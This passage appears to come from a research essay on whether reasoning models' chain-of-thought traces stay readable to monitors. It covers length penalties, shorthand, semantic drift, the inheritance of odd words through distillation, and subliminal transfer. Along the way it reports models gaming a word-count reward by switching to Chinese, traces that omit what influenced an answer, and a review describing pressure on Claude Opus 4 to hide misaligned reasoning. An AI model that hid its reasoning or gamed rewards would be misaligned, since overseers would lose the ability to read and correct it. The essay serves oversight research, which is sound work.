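| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.0%, 1,465 tokens | 66.1%, 255 tokens | 65.4%, 163 tokens |

On the general-knowledge questions, traces became almost 90% shorter and accuracy fell by less than three points. A similar cut in length nearly halved the score on competition mathematics. Vollmer also blames an imbalance in how training checked the answers, so the length reward may not be the only cause.

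DeepSeek compared V3.2 with Speciale, an experimental version trained with a lighter length penalty. Speciale scored 96.0% on AIME 2025 with about 23,000 tokens per problem, while V3.2 scored 93.1% with 16,000. On a harder set of olympiad questions, Speciale scored 84.5% with 45,000 tokens and V3.2 scored 78.3% with 27,000. The extra tokens probably helped, but DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks and added data and rewards for mathematical proofs.

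### What a monitor loses

Accuracy shows whether the model could do without the missing text. To find out whether an observer could do without it, Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained two Qwen models and one Olmo model, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,223 competition problems, using the cap, the target and the group penalty in turn. They then tested the models on tasks quite different from the training problems.

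One test measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. If the other models guess right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the score is 12 out of a possible 40 points, or 30%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 comparisons. But in one case the group penalty shortened traces by 65% and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

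Most of the losses came from models becoming less consistent, so even a perfect explanation would have predicted their answers less well. Before training, the Olmo model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its traces described this. After training with a 1,000-token target, the traces still listed glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer followed it reliably. The explanation was still readable, but the score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

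In the other test, a monitor had to tell from the trace whether something in the prompt had influenced the answer. When that influence was the user's opinions, the monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened by describing the user's views.

The results were worse for medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis. With a target of 512 tokens, monitorability fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. In one Qwen model, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored the remark in 40% of the cases where the model gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. In the other Qwen model, traces more often mentioned the remark only as confirmation of the model's own reasoning. One trace read "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".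 The sentence is good English, but it omits that the colleagues' opinion changed the answer.

Monitorability tended to drop more when training had cut a model's traces by a larger fraction of their original length (rank correlation 0.68). Absolute length mattered less. Olmo's shortest traces were longer than those of a Qwen model trained with the cap, but they scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the Qwen model.

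Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test readability separately, so a monitor might have missed some influences because the wording was unclear. Their examples suggest that the cause was missing content instead. Kaufmann's coin-tracking experiment is better evidence that abbreviations themselves can make a monitor fail.

A length penalty can also change which language a model uses. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalized the number of words in a trace and found no consistent effect on monitorability, but some models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. A translator could still read this reasoning. The models probably switched because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by their spaces would count a long sentence as one word.

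### The shorthand in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces

V3.2 is a good model to check for compressed language, because DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty and anyone can read its traces. 1a3orn gave it puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. A program can generate endless puzzles of this kind, so the model had almost certainly not seen these before.

Early in a trace, V3.2 wrote mostly complete sentences, with an occasional missing verb. Later it dropped more verbs, left out spaces and wrote in fragments. 1a3orn checked this with two rough measures and found that words such as "is" and "are" became rarer as a trace went on, and that more punctuation marks had no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4". A few Chinese words also appeared in the English text, such as 至少 ("at least"), which made sense in context.

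All this could be the start of a private language that saves tokens. But when 1a3orn counted the tokens, the abbreviations often saved nothing:

| Full name | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

Reusing the abbreviations did not make up for the extra tokens, at least in the later passage 1a3orn checked. That passage was 92 tokens long with the abbreviations and 89 with the names written out in full.

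Writing "Dg" saves a person a keystroke, but in V3.2 it takes one more token than the full word. The abbreviation therefore makes sense as an imitation of human notes, but very little sense as a way to avoid a token penalty.

A mistake in the Chinese words also suggests that the model learned its shorthand from people. In one trace the model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced *dào*. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing from a list of characters, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one. The model presumably learned the error from people who were typing fast. 1a3orn has seen only a few such mistakes, but there would be no reason to expect any if the model had invented a new code. After reading hundreds of traces from several open models, 1a3orn concluded that their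 shorthand consistently imitates people's.

This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but it doesn't show what the penalty did. If a note-like trace drops 300 small words and wastes ten tokens on clumsy abbreviations, it is still 290 tokens shorter, and training reinforces the abbreviations along with everything else. The penalty could have made human-style notes more common without making each abbreviation more efficient. At 0.0001 per token, ten wasted tokens lower the reward by only 0.001, probably too little to matter within a few thousand updates.

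Traces that get terser from beginning to end also don't show that the model got terser over training. People's notes get terser in the same way, and V3.2 may have written like this before DeepSeek applied any penalty. Speciale was trained with a lighter penalty, so running the same puzzles on it would help test this. If its traces were just as terse at the same length, the penalty would be a less likely explanation.

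1a3orn's counts come from one model and one narrow kind of puzzle, which gives a model little reason to coin new terms. DeepSeek also rewarded V3.2 for language consistency, so the rarity of Chinese in its traces is weak evidence of what outcome rewards would do alone. In early experiments without such a reward, Mistral's models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian, although the text was coherent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language stable without reducing mathematics performance, but coding performance fell slightly.

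When training V3.2, DeepSeek also excluded the least likely tokens from the model's attempts, and applied the same restriction when updating the model. DeepSeek found that this helped preserve language consistency. V3.2 therefore had fewer chances than some other models to try a strange word and be rewarded for it.

### Dense writing outside the trace

Some readers have a similar complaint about models' answers to users. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions known to slow human readers. They analysed only final replies and essays, so their survey has no direct evidence about reasoning traces.

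The sample contained 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine were leading or nearly leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, and five were smaller Llama and Olmo models. The comparison texts were film subtitles, posts from question-and-answer sites, Wikipedia and 2,934 highly rated school essays.

| Construction | Example from a model |
|---|---|
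| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |

They also measured rare word sequences and the distance between words that depend on each other grammatically.

All nine leading models used more inanimate subjects and rare word sequences than human writers did. In conversation, most also stacked more nouns, left out "that" more often and put related words further apart. But the human figures for inanimate subjects and rare sequences came only from the essays, which were written by people aged about 11 to 18. Adults who write for a living might write more like the models.

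In a second comparison, which doesn't depend on human writers, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The difficult constructions generally became rarer, so the models could usually have said the same thing more plainly. Machine translation tends to make any text plainer, but it changed the Llama models' text much less. Among the Olmo models, the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model.

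Despite this trend, newer models can write more plainly than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code favours dense language because no human reader has to understand the result. To test part of this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn a structured description of an event into a sentence. The model could write either "the book that the professor wrote" or "the book the professor wrote". Both were correct, but the second was a token shorter. For two equally correct versions, the best policy shifts the log-odds in favour of the shorter one by

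$$\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per token, $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved and $\beta$ is the strength of the divergence penalty. At $\beta=0.04$ and $\lambda=0.01$, saving one token would turn an even choice into 56% to 44%. At $\lambda=0.1$ it would be 92% to 8%.

Without a divergence penalty, every length penalty tested made the model leave out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary this choice with context and tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, such as "sure the door was locked", but only one of four less closely related constructions changed. The length penalty had taught the model to leave out optional words, and the resulting sentences are all still ordinary English.

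In the runs with neither penalty, both versions earned exactly the same reward, yet after 500 updates the preference for the shorter one ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The random-walk argument for drift predicts this, though the task was tiny and the model faced the same few choices thousands of times.

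## Human inner speech, private notes and shorthand as evidence

One participant in the forum discussion, who has read o3's traces from before its safety training, compares them to notes typed on a phone in a personal shorthand that has changed so much over time that probably nobody else could read it. 1a3orn also sees human shorthand in models' traces but finds it reassuring, because people in a hurry drop words and invent abbreviations without leaving their own language. Both could be right about human notes and still disagree about models, since a model may not have a person's reasons for staying close to ordinary language.

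### Speech for oneself

Young children often talk aloud to themselves while they play. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in *Thinking and Speech* (1934) that this talk turns into silent inner speech. Jean Piaget had taken it for immature speech that fades as children learn to consider their listeners. If Piaget was right, what remains of it should become easier for others to understand as children grow up, but Vygotsky found that it became harder. Three-year-olds talked to themselves much as they talked to other people. The two kinds of speech differed most at seven, when children had nearly stopped talking to themselves aloud.

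The children tended to leave out the subject of a sentence and keep the predicate, the part that says something about the subject. Adults do the same when the subject is obvious, as when someone waiting with others for the B tram says "It's coming". The subject is always obvious in a person's own head, so Vygotsky concluded that inner speech consists entirely of predicates.

The coin-tracking trace "H T T" leaves out its subject, the coin, in the same way. A monitor that also sees the question can infer the missing subject.

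Vygotsky also described a change that is harder to undo, in which a word used privately absorbs associations from its context until it no longer means what it means to other people. He compared this to the title of Gogol's *Dead Souls*, which at first refers to dead serfs who are still on the official lists, and by the end also covers the living characters. Explaining the title fully would mean retelling the book. This change is closer to semantic drift than to compression, so a monitor can't learn from the question what "illusions" has come to mean in a model's reasoning.

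Later research supports much of Vygotsky's account of childhood. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's *Inner Speech* (2015) reports that nearly all young children talk to themselves, and that this talk shows some of the abbreviation he described. There is less support for his claim that inner speech always consists of bare predicates. Fernyhough had proposed that inner speech is normally condensed, but that people expand it into something more like a conversation when they are stressed or a task is difficult. *The ConDialInt Model* likewise treats condensation as one of several dimensions on which inner speech varies.

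In student questionnaires, 36.1% of responses indicated at least some experience of condensed inner speech, compared with 77.2% for inner speech that resembles a conversation. Other researchers give people a beeper that goes off at random and ask what was in their minds just before each beep. The inner speech people report is generally in complete sentences and ordinary words. These reports could understate how condensed inner speech is, because people may fill out fragments when describing them. The method also puts thinking without words in a separate category, which might include the most condensed speech.

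An experiment in the same review suggests why people don't condense everything. Participants switched between tasks when shown either a full word, such as "shape", or its first letter. Some had to keep repeating irrelevant words, which interferes with inner speech. This made switching harder after a letter but not after a full word. People were apparently using inner speech to turn the letter back into the word. An abbreviation therefore takes more work to read, even for the person who wrote it, so it may not be worth using on a hard problem. This favours 1a3orn's side, at least for compression.

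### Shorthand that others can learn

Experts can condense much further than this and still understand each other. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players positions from real games for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right place, and a beginner about four. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single units. They tested only three players, but chunking has since become a standard explanation of expert memory.

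Any chess player can place the king and a rook from the note "castled kingside", because chess players already know the pattern. Similarly, a reasoning trace full of standard jargon could be very terse and still readable to another model with similar pretraining. But if reinforcement learning teaches a model a pattern that nobody else has learned, an outside reader won't understand a short name for it.

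A reader can decode stenography using a manual. Samuel Pepys wrote his diary in the 1660s in a published shorthand. John Smith spent about three years deciphering it in the nineteenth century, unaware that Pepys's library contained the key. The signs had fixed meanings, so a stranger could look them up or work them out. Nobody has written a manual for o3's odd vocabulary, and it may be impossible to write one if the terms have no fixed meanings.

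Doctors' notes are somewhere in between, because other people have to act on them. "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, tells them not to use it. A misreading can harm a patient, so the profession has a reason to correct its shorthand. Outcome-based training, by contrast, doesn't correct a model when a monitor misreads its trace.

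Mathematical notation is better evidence for 1a3orn's view that people add to a language instead of replacing it. But the notations we know about are a biased sample, because they had to be teachable. In 1879 the logician Gottlob Frege published a two-dimensional notation that hardly anyone else adopted, and his ideas survived mainly in other people's symbols. Notations that their inventors never published have mostly disappeared, so we can't learn from the historical record how strange a notation might become if nobody else had to read it.

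### Does Lojban's failure count?

1a3orn's other historical argument, that Lojban has played no part in important discoveries, would be good evidence if many scientists had tried the language. Suppose 200 people speak Lojban well, and one person in 100,000 with their education makes an important discovery. If Lojban made its speakers ten times as likely to make one, we should still expect only

$$200\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 10=0.02$$

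discoveries. The observed total of zero is almost equally likely whether the language helps a great deal or not at all.

Lojban also has drawbacks that a model wouldn't face in the same form. An adult has to learn it as a foreign language, then translate any discovery for colleagues. Reduced ambiguity also may not be what scientists most need, since mathematicians can already define a term precisely in English when they have to.

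People who work on one problem for years provide stronger evidence. They have every reason to try anything that helps, yet they still seem to think and write in their ordinary language with some added symbols. A few symbols probably provide most of the benefit of a new language for a small fraction of the effort. The same could be true for models, which is a reason to expect new terms before a new language. But these people also expect to publish, so their habits don't show what would happen without readers.

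### Languages passed from learner to learner

Experiments can show what happens to a language when its users don't need to communicate. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked people to learn an "alien" language with a word for each of 27 pictures. The pictures combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion, and the original words were random strings of syllables. Each person studied about half the words, then named all 27 pictures. Their answers became the language for the next person, and so on through ten people. Nobody knew they were learning from an earlier participant, and the researchers told everyone simply to reproduce the language.

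In all four chains, the language became easier to learn by losing words. The number of words fell from 27 to between two and five. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything moving horizontally and "poi" anything moving in a spiral, whatever its shape or colour. Some later learners reproduced the whole language perfectly, including words for pictures they hadn't studied.

This simplicity reduced how much information the words could convey. Picking out one of 27 equally likely pictures takes $\log_2 27\approx4.75$ bits. A choice among five words conveys at most $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits, and a choice between two words conveys at most one bit.

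In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues filtered what each person studied, so that a word that stood for several pictures appeared with only one of them. The final languages now had 12 to 23 words, with more internal structure. In one chain, almost every word had a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for motion. The learners didn't know about the filter, so they weren't creating this structure on purpose.

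Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, replaced this artificial filter with real communication. Two people learned a language and used it to tell each other which picture to choose, and a new pair then learned the words they had used. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, explains that structure emerged here too, but not when the same two people kept playing together. Those pairs kept a separate, unrelated word for each picture.

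In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) suspected that two people with a fixed set of pictures could memorise everything. So they put people in groups of four, had them talk in changing pairs, and kept adding new things to talk about. Structured languages emerged without any new learners.

| Experiment | New learners | Need to distinguish meanings | Final language |
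|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of single learners | Yes | No | Few words, each with many meanings |
| Chain with ambiguous words removed | Yes | Imposed by the filter | More words, often built from reusable parts |
| Chain of communicating pairs | Yes | Yes | Words built from reusable parts |
| Same pair throughout | No | Yes | A separate word for each meaning |
| Group of four with a growing set of meanings | No | Yes | Words built from reusable parts |

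Outcome-based training differs from the chain of single learners because the model has to read its own trace to reach the answer, even though nobody rewards it for communicating. If it used one word for both 340 and 68, it would get the sum wrong. So training should preserve the distinctions the model needs, but the model may lose others that only a monitor needs.

The pair who kept playing together seems a better comparison for a reasoning model. They understood each other well with words that a newcomer would have had to memorise one by one, which supports the worry about private vocabulary. However, their language started out random and hardly changed, because it already worked. A reasoning model starts with English, which also works. Like Raviv's groups, it must also handle a huge variety of problems, which should favour keeping a systematic language over memorising special words for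 everything. Training a new model on an older one's traces would add the learner that the pair lacked, but that learner is another model and may not need what a person needs to follow the traces.

### How far the comparison with people goes

A model's reasoning trace is closer to inner speech than to notes in how much it can leave out. People usually write notes to read later, when they will have forgotten some of the subject. A model reads its trace immediately, with the question and everything it has written still available, so it can omit more than a person taking notes would.

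Unlike inner speech, a model's reasoning may have to stay written out. Children in Vygotsky's experiments mainly became quieter when they couldn't expect to be understood. When he placed them among children who were deaf or spoke a different language, most stopped talking to themselves, and the rest did so about one-eighth as much. In a later experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, three- and four-year-olds made more comments aloud when another person was in the room, but the number of mumbled or incomplete remarks didn't change. Children can finish a thought silently, but current models can do this only to a limited extent, so on hard problems they might keep writing in the abbreviated form that children use briefly before their self-talk becomes silent.

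A person can plan, define and start using a new notation in an afternoon, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen usages that the model happens to produce. Elaborate inventions are therefore less likely in a model than in a person. Small accidental changes happen in both, but daily conversation reminds people what words mean to others. Training that includes answers in ordinary prose has a similar effect on a model, though the effect is much weaker when the answer is just a number, such as "408".

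People and models also have different incentives to be brief. People abbreviate to save writing, while models under a length penalty may do so to save tokens, though V3.2's "Dg" for "Dog" shows that copying human shorthand can use more tokens instead. Without such a penalty, a model has little similar incentive to abbreviate, so the human evidence gives much less reason to expect compression, but the meaning of a word can still change.

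People can usually expand their notes when somebody asks. An unreadable trace would be much less of a problem for oversight if the model could reliably explain it. The participant who compared o3's traces to phone notes would like researchers to train a model to rewrite drifted traces in plain language. But such a model might produce a fluent explanation by solving the problem again, much as a person might invent a sensible meaning for an old note. Researchers could check for this by planting a mistake in the trace, as in the restatement test, and seeing whether the rewrite keeps it.

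## Whether odd wording passes from one model to the next

A developer can use one reasoning model's traces to train the next. If the old model's wording has become odd, the new model may learn that wording before its own outcome-based training begins, and then drift further. But the developer chooses which traces to reuse, and selecting readable ones could make the language plainer with each generation.

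### One round of the cycle

Suppose outcome-based training has led a model to write "beside" for "plus" in one sum out of a thousand. The developer gives this model a large set of problems and samples several traces for each. A program keeps the traces that reach the right answer. It would keep "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 beside 68 is 408" because it checks only the final answer, 408.

The developer then mid-trains the successor on these traces. In outcome-based training, the older model had to come up with "beside" by itself and still get the sum right to earn a reward. The successor only has to predict the next token of a trace that a program has already checked. It learns to write "beside" after 340, and to continue from "340 beside 68" to 408, whether or not the word ever helped. This weakens Roger's argument that a new usage has to work before a model has practised reading it, because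 the successor gets that practice in mid-training, before the usage has to work.

The successor then goes through its own outcome-based training, during which the word may spread or fade. The resulting traces become training material for the next model.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not an estimate, shows how much depends on filtering. Suppose each round of training multiplies the rate of an odd usage by $g$, and the developer removes a fraction $f$ of the cases before the next round. The rate then changes each round by a factor of

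$$g(1-f).$$

With $g=3$:

| Share of cases removed | Change per round | Change after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 3 | × 81 |
| 50% | × 1.5 | × 5 |
| 67% | × 1 | none |
| 80% | × 0.6 | down to about an eighth |

To make the usage rarer, the developer has to remove more than $1-1/g$ of the cases, which is two-thirds here. That is much easier for a word somebody has noticed than for an ordinary-looking one like "watchers".

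Outcome-based training may also introduce new odd usages in every round. If it adds $s$ of them per million tokens each time, and the filter removes 80%, the total settles at

$$\frac{s}{1-0.6}=2.5s,$$

so even a fairly strong filter would limit the problem without ending it.

### o3's words in GPT-5 and its successors

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published excerpts from the reasoning of two OpenAI models that came after o3. Sullivan and Koller reprint one excerpt from GPT-5 that contains the phrase "Ear illusions" and has stray quotation marks where one would expect words. Forum participants report finding "overshadow" and "marinade", two more words that recur in o3's reasoning, in GPT-5's traces.

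In November 2025, METR analysed 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one, while considering whether to reuse old solutions to programming problems, the model writes that some might be invalid because of "code illusions". A reader can guess roughly what this means. METR found several passages of non-standard language like those in GPT-5. It also found limited evidence that such passages were less common than in GPT-5, but considered the sample too small to draw confident conclusions. METR (2026) also had access to the raw traces of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its published report includes no excerpts from them and doesn't discuss their wording.

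1a3orn and others infer from the shared words that OpenAI began the later models' training with o3's reasoning traces. OpenAI's public statements are compatible with this but don't confirm it. According to Coconote's transcript of the GPT-5 launch, an OpenAI researcher said the company had used o3 to create a "synthetic curriculum" for the new model. A curriculum could consist of worked explanations, without any of o3's raw reasoning. In The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, describes GPT-5 as roughly an o3.1. That description would fit a model trained on o3's traces, but also one made by training o3 further.

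Perhaps the same words simply arose twice. That would be surprising if drift is random, and Sullivan and Koller did find that separate training runs drift in different directions. Suppose each run picks ten odd words at random from 10,000 candidates. The expected number of words in common is

$$\frac{10\times10}{10{,}000}=0.01,$$

so three shared words would be an extraordinary coincidence. But the candidates wouldn't be equally likely in practice. Two runs that start from the same pretrained model might favour the same few words, and Sullivan and Koller's experiments used very small models. GPT-5 probably did inherit its odd words from o3, or from some model that both learned from. The evidence doesn't show whether they came through traces or through the weights themselves.

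Inheritance also can't easily explain the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex. A habit that passed steadily from model to model should have grown, but a GPT-5.2 version used slightly fewer foreign words than GPT-5 did. Something new in GPT-5.3-Codex's training is a more likely cause.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one case of an odd word spreading through reused text, although in answers to users and not in reasoning traces. OpenAI's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

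OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score an answer higher if it contained one of the two words. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, though the reward never applied to them. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the developer reuses the model's outputs as training examples, and the next model becomes more likely to use the word. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality,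 but it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This is good evidence that a verbal habit can outlast the reward that created it. It doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reused examples, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without them. The reward in this case was also for style, so it acted directly on wording, unlike an outcome reward.

The case also shows why filtering may come too late. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so $f$ was effectively zero for a while. A search for similar words found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a plain list of banned words would have removed good examples too. Everyone at OpenAI could see the goblins, but far fewer people read raw traces, so an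 odd word there could go unnoticed for longer.

### What a student model copies

Controlled experiments can show which behaviors a model learned from another model's traces and which it already had. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. They first fine-tuned it on 40,000 traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3. Next they sampled eight traces per reaction from the fine-tuned model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Finally they trained it to prefer its own correct traces to its incorrect ones.

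At each stage they counted traces with a phrase that signals a change of mind, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider":

| Source of the traces | Share with such a phrase |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.6% |
| Student after learning from Kimi K3 | 12.6% |
| After training on its own correct traces | 13.6% |
| After preference training | 14.6% |

The student dropped a habit that had appeared in all its traces and ended up close to its teacher. Two more rounds of training on its own correct traces barely changed the style it had inherited. In terms of the earlier calculation, each round multiplied the rate by about 1.08 when nobody filtered for wording. However, both styles are ordinary English, and these rounds didn't include the large-scale reinforcement learning that might amplify an odd word.

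A student model may also copy a phrase without its function. When Aneesh and colleagues told the student to consider alternatives, it used such phrases about 2.4 times as often but didn't become more accurate. Similarly, even if "illusions" helped o3 reason, a successor could repeat the word without getting any benefit from it.

Some evidence suggests that students pick up more than phrasing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from a Qwen model that had itself learned from R1. Afterwards, the student's attention more closely matched its teacher's on which sentences in a trace were most important. A student that learns to read a trace as its teacher does could learn what "beside" means as well as the word itself. The result comes from 128 traces, and the researchers call it a first sanity check.

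Sullivan and Koller's proof that fine-tuning limits drift offers less protection here than it seems to, because the limit depends on how far the training examples are from human language. It allows more drift when a model learns from an older model's drifted traces than when it learns from human writing. Each generation trains on new examples, so no single limit applies to every generation.

### What gets past a filter

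A filter that removes particular content may leave the rest of a teacher model's style intact. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 39% to 84% of the output of a teacher with an unsafe habit, but a simple classifier based on word counts could still perfectly separate what remained from the original model's output. The teacher's plans always opened with a command and were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with 65 or 66 for the original model. By analogy, a developer could delete every "overshadow" from o3's traces and still pass on their clipped grammar to another model.

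A word can come back even after a filter has removed every instance of it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained a letter and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new copy on numbers from the previous one, so only the first model was fine-tuned on text about owls.

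When asked to choose an animal, the first model always mentioned owls, and the original model never did. The rate was 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the initial drop, each generation kept an average of about 90% of the previous one's rate, even though the filter had let no words through. Picking up a trait from seemingly unrelated data is called subliminal learning. Earlier work had found it with reasoning traces as well as numbers.

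A model could also have the trait without showing it in its output. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) was empty, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted toward those of the owl-loving models. Counting words under one set of conditions could therefore miss a habit that reappears under another.

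Vo and colleagues' experiments don't rule out that filters could remove o3's vocabulary. They chose two of their three starting models because most of the numbers those models produced would pass the filter. Every generation also shared the same original model, which this kind of transfer usually requires. And they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, and according to Vo and colleagues, it disappeared in that work when all the weights were trained. Large developers may well train all the weights in mid-training. For them, the ordinary copying of words that a filter misses seems a much bigger concern.

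### When selection cleans the language

Selecting traces can also reduce odd wording unintentionally. Suppose a fifth of a model's traces contain gibberish, and these reach the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. Keeping only correct traces cuts the share with gibberish from 20% to 11%. Choosing the shortest correct trace for each problem would also remove most repetitive loops, since each repetition of a word like "disclaim" adds tokens.

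Neither rule removes a harmless substitution such as "beside" for "plus", because it changes neither the answer nor the trace's length. Choosing short traces could make compression worse by favouring traces that leave out small words. To catch semantic drift, the developer has to select for readability itself, which is a form of trace supervision.

One forum participant asked why OpenAI wouldn't filter out traces with odd wording before training on o3's traces, and suggested that almost all of them might contain some. If odd words appeared independently, once every 2,000 tokens on average, about 61% of 1,000-token traces would have none, but only 0.7% of 10,000-token traces. Discarding every affected trace would leave mostly short ones, probably on easier problems. To keep the long ones, a developer would have to tolerate some odd words or rewrite the text.

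A model can also pass on plain traces. If an odd usage starts at one per billion tokens, it stays below one per ten million after four unfiltered rounds at $g=3$. Yu's experiment with worked examples suggests that a plain style learned at the start can persist through outcome-based training. Anthropic's reuse of older Claude traces may have worked the same way.

The reasoning traces of OpenAI's models may be getting plainer as well. The commenter on o3 reports that the traces of newer models in the GPT-5 line are much closer to ordinary English, and suspects that OpenAI trained on the traces to achieve this. 1a3orn had expected the odd language to disappear eventually because it brings no benefit.

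Developers have published little that would help decide between these explanations. Reflection has at least said that it filtered Beam's examples and avoided relying on any single model's style. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes filtering training data for quality, personal information and harmful content, and OpenAI's description for GPT-5.4 Thinking is nearly identical. Neither mentions the wording of reasoning traces. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained GPT-5 on o3's traces or, if it did, how many odd words it removed first.

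## Whether readable models were trained to be readable

Most current reasoning models write traces that a person can follow without much trouble. nostalgebraist concludes that o3 is the exception and needs a special explanation. Schoen suspects that developers have trained the other models' traces, on purpose or by accident. (The commenter on o3 in these discussions is very probably Schoen himself. The comments repeat a post from his X account in the first person, and Jozdien, replying under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, refers to "Bronson's claims".)

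Models could produce readable traces either because pretraining anchors them in ordinary language or because supervision of their traces keeps them from drifting away from it, so readable traces alone can't show which view is right. How strongly a readable model supports the anchoring view depends on how common trace supervision is. Suppose that 95% of models are readable if the anchoring view is right, with or without supervision, and that if models drift instead, 90% are readable with supervision and 20% without it.

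| Share of models with supervised traces | Share readable if models drift | How far one readable model favours anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 83% | 1.1 to 1 |

If nearly every developer supervises reasoning traces, a readable model is almost no evidence that reasoning stays readable as outcome-based reinforcement learning scales, because the supervision could explain the readability. Additional readable models provide little more evidence if their developers all use similar methods. So we need to know how each developer trained its model.

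### Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's older models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, according to a footnote in the company's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the effect could have lasted because Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models early in its training. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to the models with the incentive.

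For newer models, Anthropic's policy was to leave the trace alone. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the trace. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists three incidents in which the training signal could depend on traces. (CoT stands for chain of thought.)

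| Models | Apparent cause | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | "Limited", according to an outside review |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Technical error that let reward code read traces | About 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes |

The outside review, quoted in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, describes the pressure on Opus 4 as pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. The review relies on answers Anthropic gave privately.

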